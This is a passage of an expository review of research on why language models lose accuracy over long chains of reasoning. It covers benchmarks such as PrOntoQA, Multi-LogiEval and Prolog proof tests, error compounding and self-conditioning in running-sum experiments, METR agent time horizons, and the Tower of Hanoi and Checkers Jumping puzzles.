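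Saparov and He looked for where each failed proof went wrong by finding the first step that departed from the known proof. In text-davinci-002, that step was far more often a step down a wrong branch than an invalid step. Smaller models more often departed with an invalid step or a shortcut.

One five-step question asked whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The model correctly worked out that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. It then needed the rule that dumpuses are not hot, but it applied the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses. From there it reached "Alex is a numpus". No stated rule led any further, and the model invented one, that numpuses are jompuses, which led back to "Alex is a zumpus". It concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True", although Alex is not hot. The invented rule is the invalid step, but the proof went wrong two steps earlier, when the model chose the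 rule about vumpuses.

The model sometimes returned to the correct proof after departing from it, though this became less likely the longer it stayed away. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 questions each. Sampling 40 solutions and choosing the one with the most support gave 56% valid proofs, and showing the model examples that explored a dead end and then backtracked gave 55%. Neither significantly improved on the 54.5% baseline.

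InstructGPT's conclusions usually followed from the rules, which is evidence against the claim that language models "cannot do logic". A model that could not apply modus ponens would often draw conclusions that did not follow. InstructGPT was bad at choosing which conclusions to draw, so it needed a better method of search. A checker that rejects invalid steps would not have fixed this, because it would have accepted the line about vumpuses.

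The finding narrows the claim but does not refute it, because choosing useful steps is a large part of proving anything. The finding also covers only one rule of inference, and the model did not rely on the stated rules alone. When the categories were real and the rules true, its accuracy did not fall as the number of steps rose from three to five, because it could use background knowledge to skip some steps.

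Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, found a similar weakness in Llama 3.1 8B when it answered questions by following links through a database of facts. They compared picking the most promising link at each point with looking several links ahead. The strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when the researchers forced a tempting wrong one. They conclude that reasoning is different from planning, but this partly follows from their definition of reasoning as choosing whatever step scores best at the time. A model that writes out several options and returns to an earlier point is already doing some planning.

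### Accuracy by depth and type of logic

Later tests use more rules of inference. PrOntoQA-OOD, a 2023 extension, covers a complete set of deduction rules, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). *Multi-LogiEval* (Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) combines 33 rules and reasoning patterns into 1,552 short stories with yes-or-no questions that take one to five steps to answer.

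In one two-step story, Olivia's photographs will win awards if she takes them in the golden hours. She either took them then or focused on rare wildlife, or both. Her latest photographs won nothing, and the solver is asked whether she focused on rare wildlife. The solver has to conclude first that she did not take them in the golden hours (modus tollens), and then that she focused on rare wildlife (disjunctive syllogism).

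The questions cover three types of logic. Propositional logic deals with whole statements, as in Olivia's case, and first-order logic adds general statements about everyone or everything. Non-monotonic logic deals with default conclusions that new information can overturn, such as "employees at that office normally get free lunch". The table shows the average accuracy of six models (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini-Pro, Yi-34B, Orca-2-13B and Mistral-7B), with GPT-4's propositional results in the last column.

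| Steps | Propositional | First-order | Non-monotonic | GPT-4, propositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 83.2% | 35.6% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 59.8% | 41.0% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 51.7% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 55.8% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 43.0% | 33.0% | 55.8% | 66.7% |

Accuracy falls with depth in propositional and first-order logic but rises in non-monotonic logic. The deeper non-monotonic questions combine a single default rule with more and more ordinary deductions, which Patel and colleagues think give the model helpful extra evidence. Only 20 non-monotonic questions have depth 5, but the trend shows that the number of steps alone does not determine difficulty.

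The answers are also unbalanced, since 1,126 of the 1,552 are "yes". Patel and colleagues calculate that guessing at random in proportion to how often each answer occurs would score 83.3% at depth 5, which implies that about nine in ten of the answers there are the same, presumably "yes". Orca-2-13B got only 6.7% of the five-step first-order questions right, so it must have answered "no" to nearly all of them. The averages may therefore fall largely because models answer "no" more often when the proofs are long. A model could do that without making any invalid deduction, if it simply failed to find the proof.

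### Proofs that stop too early

PrOntoQA is too easy for current models. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), five models averaged 99.5% on 200 of its questions when they wrote out short reasoning. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Canoğlu and Qara also tested them on three harder benchmarks, on which a model can answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". The models had to list the premises for each step, and a theorem prover then checked whether the step followed from those premises.

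The prover accepted 93% of the steps. The rate of rejection depended heavily on the kind of inference:

| Kind of step, as labelled by the model | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Joining two statements with "and" | 1.9% |
| Modus ponens | 2.8% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | 4.0% |
| Applying a general statement to an individual | 11.5% |
| Several inferences in one step | 21.5% |
| Restating a claim in other words | 28.7% |

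A rejected step is not always invalid. In one problem, the rules concerned restaurants and the model applied them to Subway. The prover rejected this step because the premises did not include the fact that Subway is a restaurant. In about a quarter of the rejected steps that combined several inferences, the model's explanation included a premise that was missing from its list of premises.

Although most steps were valid, the models often failed to reach an answer. On ProverQA, whose proofs take six to nine steps, they answered "uncertain" to 47.4% of the questions that had a definite answer and gave the opposite of the right answer to only 1.4%. When a model wrongly answered "uncertain", the prover had usually accepted every step, but these proofs were about half as long as the successful ones (4.9 steps compared with 8.7).

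The same thing happened on ProofWriter, a benchmark with proofs of one to five steps. The share of wrong "uncertain" answers rose from 2.0% at one step to 16.7% at two and about 25% at three to five. Most of these answers came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, so the rise was not a general effect of proof depth.

In one of these problems, Bob is cold and red, and the question is whether he is green. The rules imply that he is smart, then furry, then big, then kind, and therefore not green. Grok 4.3 correctly wrote that Bob is smart but went no further. It answered "uncertain" on the grounds that no premise or derivation connected Bob to being green or not green. A checker that looked only at the listed steps would miss the invalid inference, which is in the final answer. "Uncertain" means that no proof exists either way, and that does not follow from failing to find one.

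### Reasoning models on longer proofs

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested whether reasoning models had overcome the problem of wrong branches. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it can tell which first step is right. One example has these rules:

- inesam → appddi → moeodf
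- inesam → imuack → detmi

Fae is inesam, and the goal is to prove that Fae is detmi. Both "Fae is appddi" and "Fae is imuack" are valid first steps, but a solver has to look two steps ahead to see that only "Fae is imuack" helps.

In an older test, models had to find a path through a network of numbered points. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96% on its hard problems, compared with 75% for GPT-4o, but those problems needed an average lookahead of less than two. Rameshkumar and colleagues created problems with lookaheads of up to 800, and the accuracy of the reasoning models dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough. These models also failed on long chains where every point has only one possible next step, so wrong branches cannot explain those failures.

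In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) also removed the choice between rules, by giving each relation just one. They wrote their problems in Prolog, a programming language for logic, where a rule might be that p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) both hold. The task is to decide whether the program proves a given statement. Half of the statements are provable, and the researchers made each of the others unprovable by altering one fact needed for its proof.

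All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow proofs, but most were close to the 50% chance level beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5, the best model, until depth 12, but was near chance by depth 22. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second.

Depth understates the work in these problems because it counts only the longest path through the proof. Most rules have two or more conditions, and each condition needs its own proof. The typical program grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22, and the proof needs every rule in the program. Most of the models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, so a proof that restated every rule at depth 22 would nearly reach that limit. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might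 raise accuracy on deep problems.

As the problems got deeper, several models increasingly answered "unprovable", much like the models that answered "uncertain" too often on ProverQA. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements at depth 22, and its reasoning showed context inconsistency by calling conditions unsupported when the program supported them. GPT-5.5 often made the same kind of error after starting a proof correctly, reporting that a fact or rule was missing when it was in the text.

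The bias also produced correct answers for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 recognised 84 of the 100 unprovable statements at depth 22, but identified the altered fact in only 34 of those cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised 91 and identified the fact in 11% of them. (The counts for GPT-5.5 come from the summaries that OpenAI provides, since its full reasoning is private. GPT-5.5 itself did the sorting, and the researchers checked a tenth of the problems by hand.)

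### The compositionality gap

A model can do each part of a task and still fail at the whole. Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *compositionality gap* for the difference between success on the parts and success on the whole. They tested GPT-3 models on two-part questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the gap in newer models too, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. One of its tasks is to add 100 to a number and double the result. For 7, the parts are 7 + 100 = 107 and 107 × 2 = 214, and the whole task is to get from 7 to 214.

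Suppose a model tries 100 such problems. It gets the first part right in 90, the second part right in 90, and both parts right in 82. It gets the whole problem right in 50, all of them among the 82. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines the gap as the share of problems in which both parts are right but the whole is wrong, which is 32% here. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, instead compare the success rate on the whole with the product of the success rates on the parts. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the gap is 31 percentage points.

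The two measures are close here because mistakes on the two parts are almost independent. If the model failed both parts on the same ten problems, it would get both right on the other 90, and the first measure would rise to 40%. The second would stay at 31 points.

According to Pushkin and Abbé, the gap that Press and colleagues found did not shrink as models got larger. Larger models did better on the whole task, but also on its parts. The gap measures the accuracy lost in combining the parts, but not the cause of the loss. In a proof, the model might choose the wrong rule, overlook a fact, stop early or write an invalid step that it would not have written in a shorter problem.

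### Why accuracy falls with depth

As with long calculations, accuracy would fall as proofs get longer even if every step were equally reliable, so the fall doesn't show that a model's steps become less valid. Longer proofs also usually come with more text and more branches, which may also lower accuracy. The order of the text can matter too. On five-step PrOntoQA questions, InstructGPT did worse when the rules appeared in the reverse order of the proof, although the deductions were the same.

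In the main test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, deeper problems had longer programs. To separate the effect of depth from that of text length, they wrote 50 programs of depth 10 for a second experiment and asked about statements at different depths within each one, so the amount of text stayed the same. The table shows the average accuracy of four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models).

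| Depth | Program grows with depth | Tokens | Same program at every depth | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether the program states a fact, so it needs no deduction. Yet accuracy was about 14 points lower with the longer program. With the length held constant, it fell another 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10. Nearly half of the total decline therefore came from the extra text. The other 17 points could come from each step being less reliable, but also from having more steps that are just as reliable.

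There is some direct evidence that models writing a proof make invalid steps they would not accept elsewhere. For *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write complete proofs in a simple formal language. A program checked each proof, ignoring minor slips in notation, and reported the first real error. On one of the easier sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of the proofs right, DeepSeek 3.1 got 49% and GPT-4.1 got 35%. On a harder set, o3 got 22% and o4-mini got 6%.

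Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models often had a good overall strategy but made mistakes carrying it out. Saparov and He found the reverse in InstructGPT, whose individual steps were mostly valid but badly chosen. The difference may be partly because Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested newer models, and partly because their formal proofs need a wider range of rules than Saparov and He's PrOntoQA, which needs only modus ponens.

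Models also often rejected invalid steps from their own proofs when the researchers presented the same inferences in isolation. This suggests that a step can become less reliable when it is part of a longer argument. However, the comparison changes the task as well as the context, and judging a supplied inference may be easier than producing a valid one.

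## A running sum kept over many steps

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If e is 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun (2024) added in lecture slides that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

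The same calculation works for steps: at an accuracy of p per step, the chance of getting t steps in a row right is pᵗ. To find the number of steps H at which this falls to a chosen level s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H·ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length and usually set s at 50%.

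| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 22 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 223 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. LeCun used the formula as a reason for pessimism, but Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from it. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a single-step test but makes the horizon ten times longer. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step each time.

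The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that a mistake on one step does not change the chance of error on the next, and that the model never corrects a mistake. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but leaves open whether real systems meet the assumptions. Bie and colleagues found roughly independent carry errors in one model, Gemma 3 27B, but that was within single additions.

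The third assumption drew the quickest objection. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer in its working and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun replied with a different argument, that small differences between a model's text and human text multiply until a long output looks unlike anything in the training data, and the model has no examples of how to recover. On this view, models should recover well from mistakes that people often make and correct in public, such as grammatical ones, but badly from mistakes in thinking that people rarely write down.

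*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models a partly written solution that contained an arithmetic error. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash redid the calculation and reached the right answer, but never mentioned the error. Other models continued from the faulty line.

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, gives a more abstract version of LeCun's argument. Liao proves that the degree to which a model's internal state favours the correct conclusion over its opposite shrinks exponentially with the length of the reasoning. But the proof assumes that every step reduces the difference between a sound chain and a faulty one by at least a fixed factor, and Liao acknowledges that the paper does not derive this assumption. The proof also excludes backtracking and outside checks. The exponential decline therefore follows from the assumptions, as it does in LeCun's version.

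### A task without planning

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task in which all the steps are alike. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). In a long proof or word problem, a model can fail at either. The team suspected that researchers had often mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning, so they gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed.

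The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words and has to add their numbers to a running total that starts at 0. In one of the paper's examples, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total after both is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39. The model never has to choose a word or remember a fact from its training.

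The researchers used two scores. *Task accuracy* requires every total so far to be correct, while *turn accuracy* requires only that the new total follow from the model's previous one. If the model writes 58 instead of 57 and then −38 instead of −39, it has failed the task. Turn accuracy does not penalise the −38, which is a propagated error, because 58 − 64 − 32 = −38. Oddly, a model that went from 58 to the true total of −39 would lose the point for that turn, because −39 does not follow from 58.

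The main experiment tested seven models: Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model received one word per turn and was told to answer without written working. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, that would mean a mistake in at least 4.5% of turns.

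The first turn is easier than the others because adding a number to 0 requires only a lookup, so Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. When they received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster in the full task, so the difficulty was in keeping a total while also looking up numbers.

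A few errors were only in format. In roughly a tenth of samples, the reply was not in the required format, and the rate was higher for Qwen3-8B because it often wrote a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" instead of only the total. These replies counted as wrong.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns in both families, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. Seven models are too few to establish a law, but the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. The reason is unclear, but a large network may contain several circuits for the same operation, which are more reliable in combination. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over several answers from Gemma3-12B. This helped only slightly, though voting on each step has helped much more with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

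### Mistakes planted in the history

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs continued. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Longer text may make errors more likely, whatever it contains, or the model's earlier mistakes in the text may lead to more mistakes. An ordinary run cannot separate these effects, because later turns follow both more text and more mistakes.

The researchers therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with others in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the text. Length cannot explain any further drop when more of the earlier answers are wrong, because it stays the same.

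Both effects appeared, but the first almost disappeared in large models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of planted errors increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

They suggest that it results from how models learn. Training rewards a model for continuing text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong totals may be another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when the prompt contains correct examples. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which could explain why size did not help. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. It also set the share of errors artificially, so it shows that mistakes cause further mistakes, but not how much this contributes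 to the decline in an ordinary run.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same two effects in long answers that a program could check item by item. Accuracy fell as the answer grew, even when the share of earlier errors stayed the same, and it also fell when the researchers planted more errors. Errors anywhere in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten items alone.

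A rising error rate shortens the horizon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that the error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ·d/L

where ε₀ is the starting rate, γ sets how fast the model loses track of earlier steps, and L is the number of steps over which it can still use them well. Adding up the risks gives a probability of success of about exp(−ε₀d − γd²/2L). The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it matters little at first and more later. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by a hundredth of a percentage point with each step. The 50% horizon is then about 54 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. In the paper's measurements, which went up to 60 steps, the extra decline was modest. A mistake at one step did make a mistake at the next more likely.

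### A wrong count that stays wrong

A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time, with reasoning switched off. For each record the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and add two numbers. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on the main test machine. It got the code or the sum wrong in 0.4% to 0.5% of steps, with no clear rise in the error rate.

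Serval then changed one of the model's own counts to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from there, and 16 to 20 steps later it was still exactly 10 too high. Each of these later counts followed correctly from the one before. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

The difference from the running sum probably has two causes. Adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding it. The history also contained only one wrong line among a hundred or more correct ones, so it did not make mistakes look normal.

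The counter nonetheless failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted an irrelevant passage before each record, while the passages had no detectable effect on the sums. Repeating the correct count before every record prevented these failures for the 200 steps tested. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

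Both propagated errors and self-conditioning seem to matter in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents (programs in which a model takes a series of actions). They judged that mistakes had led to similar ones in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, problems specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common of these problems was a wrong intermediate result that later steps used.

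### How reasoning models avoided self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error experiment on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Writing out steps does not explain this by itself, because planted errors still lowered the accuracy of Gemma3 models that were told to think step by step and given a history with written working for each turn. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. The software removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so each new turn starts with less of the old material. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. A model that ignores its last total has to add up all the words again, which takes more work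 but avoids the planted errors.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Gemma3-12B, which is not a reasoning model, stayed accurate for more turns when the researchers showed it only the most recent ones, and it did better the fewer it saw. Hiding earlier turns suits a running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. In a proof that needs a fact from fifty lines earlier, the model would no longer see that fact. Pushkin and Abbé compared two remedies on long tasks and found that separating the steps from one another mattered more than shortening the text.

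Results improved less when the researchers told the models to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns but then ran out of room for text. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Reasoning does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem, told them to verify it, and asked for a new solution. The incorrect solutions were real answers from open-weight models. The table shows accuracy on difficult problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

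| Model | 2024 problems, no draft | With one wrong draft | 2025 problems, no draft | With one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and some of their losses may be chance because the two sets had only 10 and 13 problems. Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 points on both, although it belongs to the family that had ignored planted errors in the running sum. A model can recalculate a wrong total because it is a single number, but a wrong draft also contains a method. Cheng and colleagues found signs that models copied the method. In a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it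 were. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

### How many numbers a model can add in one reply

In the experiments so far, each turn added one number. Sinha and colleagues also supplied all the words at once and searched for the most words a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, no model they tested could add more than six. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

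The last column of the next table is calculated from the 80% formula, on the assumption of a constant error rate.

| Model | Numbers added at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best without a chain of thought | at most 6 | about 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,800 |

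The named models are expensive reasoning models from 2025. The researchers tested each one on only 20 to 50 sums at a given length, so the limits are approximate. The error rates are also averages, because a reasoning model may add the numbers in groups or correct itself along the way.

A network of fixed depth can also, in principle, add a long list of numbers in parallel rather than one after another, as the theory of multiplication showed. Sinha and colleagues worried that a future model might learn to do this without written steps, so they also had models multiply a series of two-by-two matrices. Computer scientists generally believe that a network of fixed depth cannot do this for long series. Even the largest models could not reliably multiply two matrices without a chain of thought, but they could multiply substantially more with one.

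Researchers have tested later models mainly on related tasks. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) asked models which items belong together, given a list of equivalences between them. At the largest size, 144, the reasoning models GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking made errors on about 1% of problems, while Gemini 3 Flash, tested as a non-reasoning model, made errors on about 22%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate was below 1% but rose with chain length.

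*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. The average share of steps that a model completed before its first mistake fell from 94.7% to 36.1% as the procedures got longer. Most models made their first mistake in the first 10% to 40% of the procedure. Even at a constant error rate, a run that is likely to fail will usually fail in its first half, so this result does not mean that early steps are riskier. Models also used the wrong number more often when a step needed a result from further back.

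A successful long run does not refute the formula either. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes computing an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the ones before, and presents this as evidence against what it calls the pⁿ wall. But a model with 99.65% accuracy per step would complete all 196 steps half the time. To test the formula, researchers need to compare success rates at several lengths, or measure how the error rate changes within a run.

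Modest error rates still cause many failures when nobody can correct a mistake. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a questioner tries to identify an article by asking a model about it, and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Claude Opus 5 gave wrong answers in 3.3% to 20.8% of rounds, depending on the number of articles. With 16 articles, at least one wrong answer spoiled five of its eight games. Five other models together made no such errors in 40 games.

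### A few tokens with most of the risk

The formula pᵗ can fail in another way, if some parts of an answer are much riskier than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into two kinds. Key tokens depend on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge, as facts and logical connectives do. The others mostly follow from grammar and the words nearby. If an answer has n tokens, of which k are key, then

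P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that e_non approaches zero as the text provides more context, which leaves the first factor. The outcome then depends on how fast k grows. The following figures are an invented example with e_key at 1% and e_non at zero.

| Number of key tokens | Correct answers of 1,000 tokens | Correct answers of 100,000 tokens |
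|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.004% | almost none |
| 9% of them | 40% | almost none |
| The square root of n | 72% | 4% |
| 10 × log₁₀(n) | 74% | 61% |
| Never more than 30 | 74% | 74% |

As evidence that key tokens are rare, Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and a method that compressed a text by 99% with little loss of accuracy. But a fixed share of 9% would only slow the exponential decline. The decline stops being exponential only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text, which they propose as a hypothesis. They call the paper "a synthesis, not a derivation" and say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test, so its predictions are not fitted to data.

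The hypothesis is plausible for a long essay, which may depend on a few early decisions, but it offers little help with a running sum. Every turn produces a new total whose digits the model cannot infer from grammar, so the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the number of turns. Error rates can differ between steps even in a simple puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi.

### The half-life of an AI agent

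Practical tasks rarely divide into equal steps, but it is possible to measure their length by the time they take a person. The research organisation METR does this with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and related fields. For each AI agent, it estimates the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The probability of completing a task of length t would then be

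S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. T₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If this is right, the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of T₅₀. METR estimated T₅₀ at 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 80% length should be about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error. Judged by eye, his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He presented this as suggestive and called for a formal comparison.

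People's results did not fit the curve. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that the data mixed people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person failed at a constant rate.

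In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The new curve adds an exponent w:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ʷ)

If w is 1, this is the old formula. If w is below 1, the risk of failure per minute declines as the task continues. The estimate was below 1 for every agent, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The formula then gives these success rates:

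| Length of task | Constant rate (w = 1) | AI agents (w = 0.6) | People (w = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T₅₀ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T₅₀ | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times T₅₀ | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Newer agents have much longer horizons because their risk of failure is lower throughout the task, but w has hardly changed. An agent therefore does better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, but worse on short ones.

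A declining risk on METR's tasks is compatible with the running sum, where models made more mistakes as they went on, because METR's tasks vary in difficulty while every turn of the running sum is equally hard. An agent that hasn't failed after an hour is more likely to be working on one of the easier tasks, so the average risk can decline even if the risk within each task stays constant or rises. Ord described this effect in his first analysis. Agents on practical tasks can also often run their code and see that it fails, which gives them a chance to recover that they wouldn't have in the running sum.

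The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one, but the two differ greatly for short tasks. Under Ord's curve, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one twentieth of what it is under METR's, and Ord concludes that the true figure is "deeply uncertain".

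## Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping

Every turn of the running sum is equally hard, so the task cannot show what happens when a few steps are much harder than the rest. The Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping puzzles can be used to study this.

In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to place them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

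In Checkers Jumping, n red checkers stand at the left of a row and n blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them. The two colours have to swap places. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left, either by sliding into the empty cell next to them or by jumping over one checker of the other colour into the empty cell. With one checker of each colour, the row changes as follows:

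1. R _ B
2. _ R B
3. B R _
4. B _ R

Each of the 2n checkers has to travel n + 1 cells, or 2n(n + 1) cells altogether. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps and covers 2n² cells. The remaining 2n cells take one slide each. The total is n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1. With 15 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 255 moves, the same number as a Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks.

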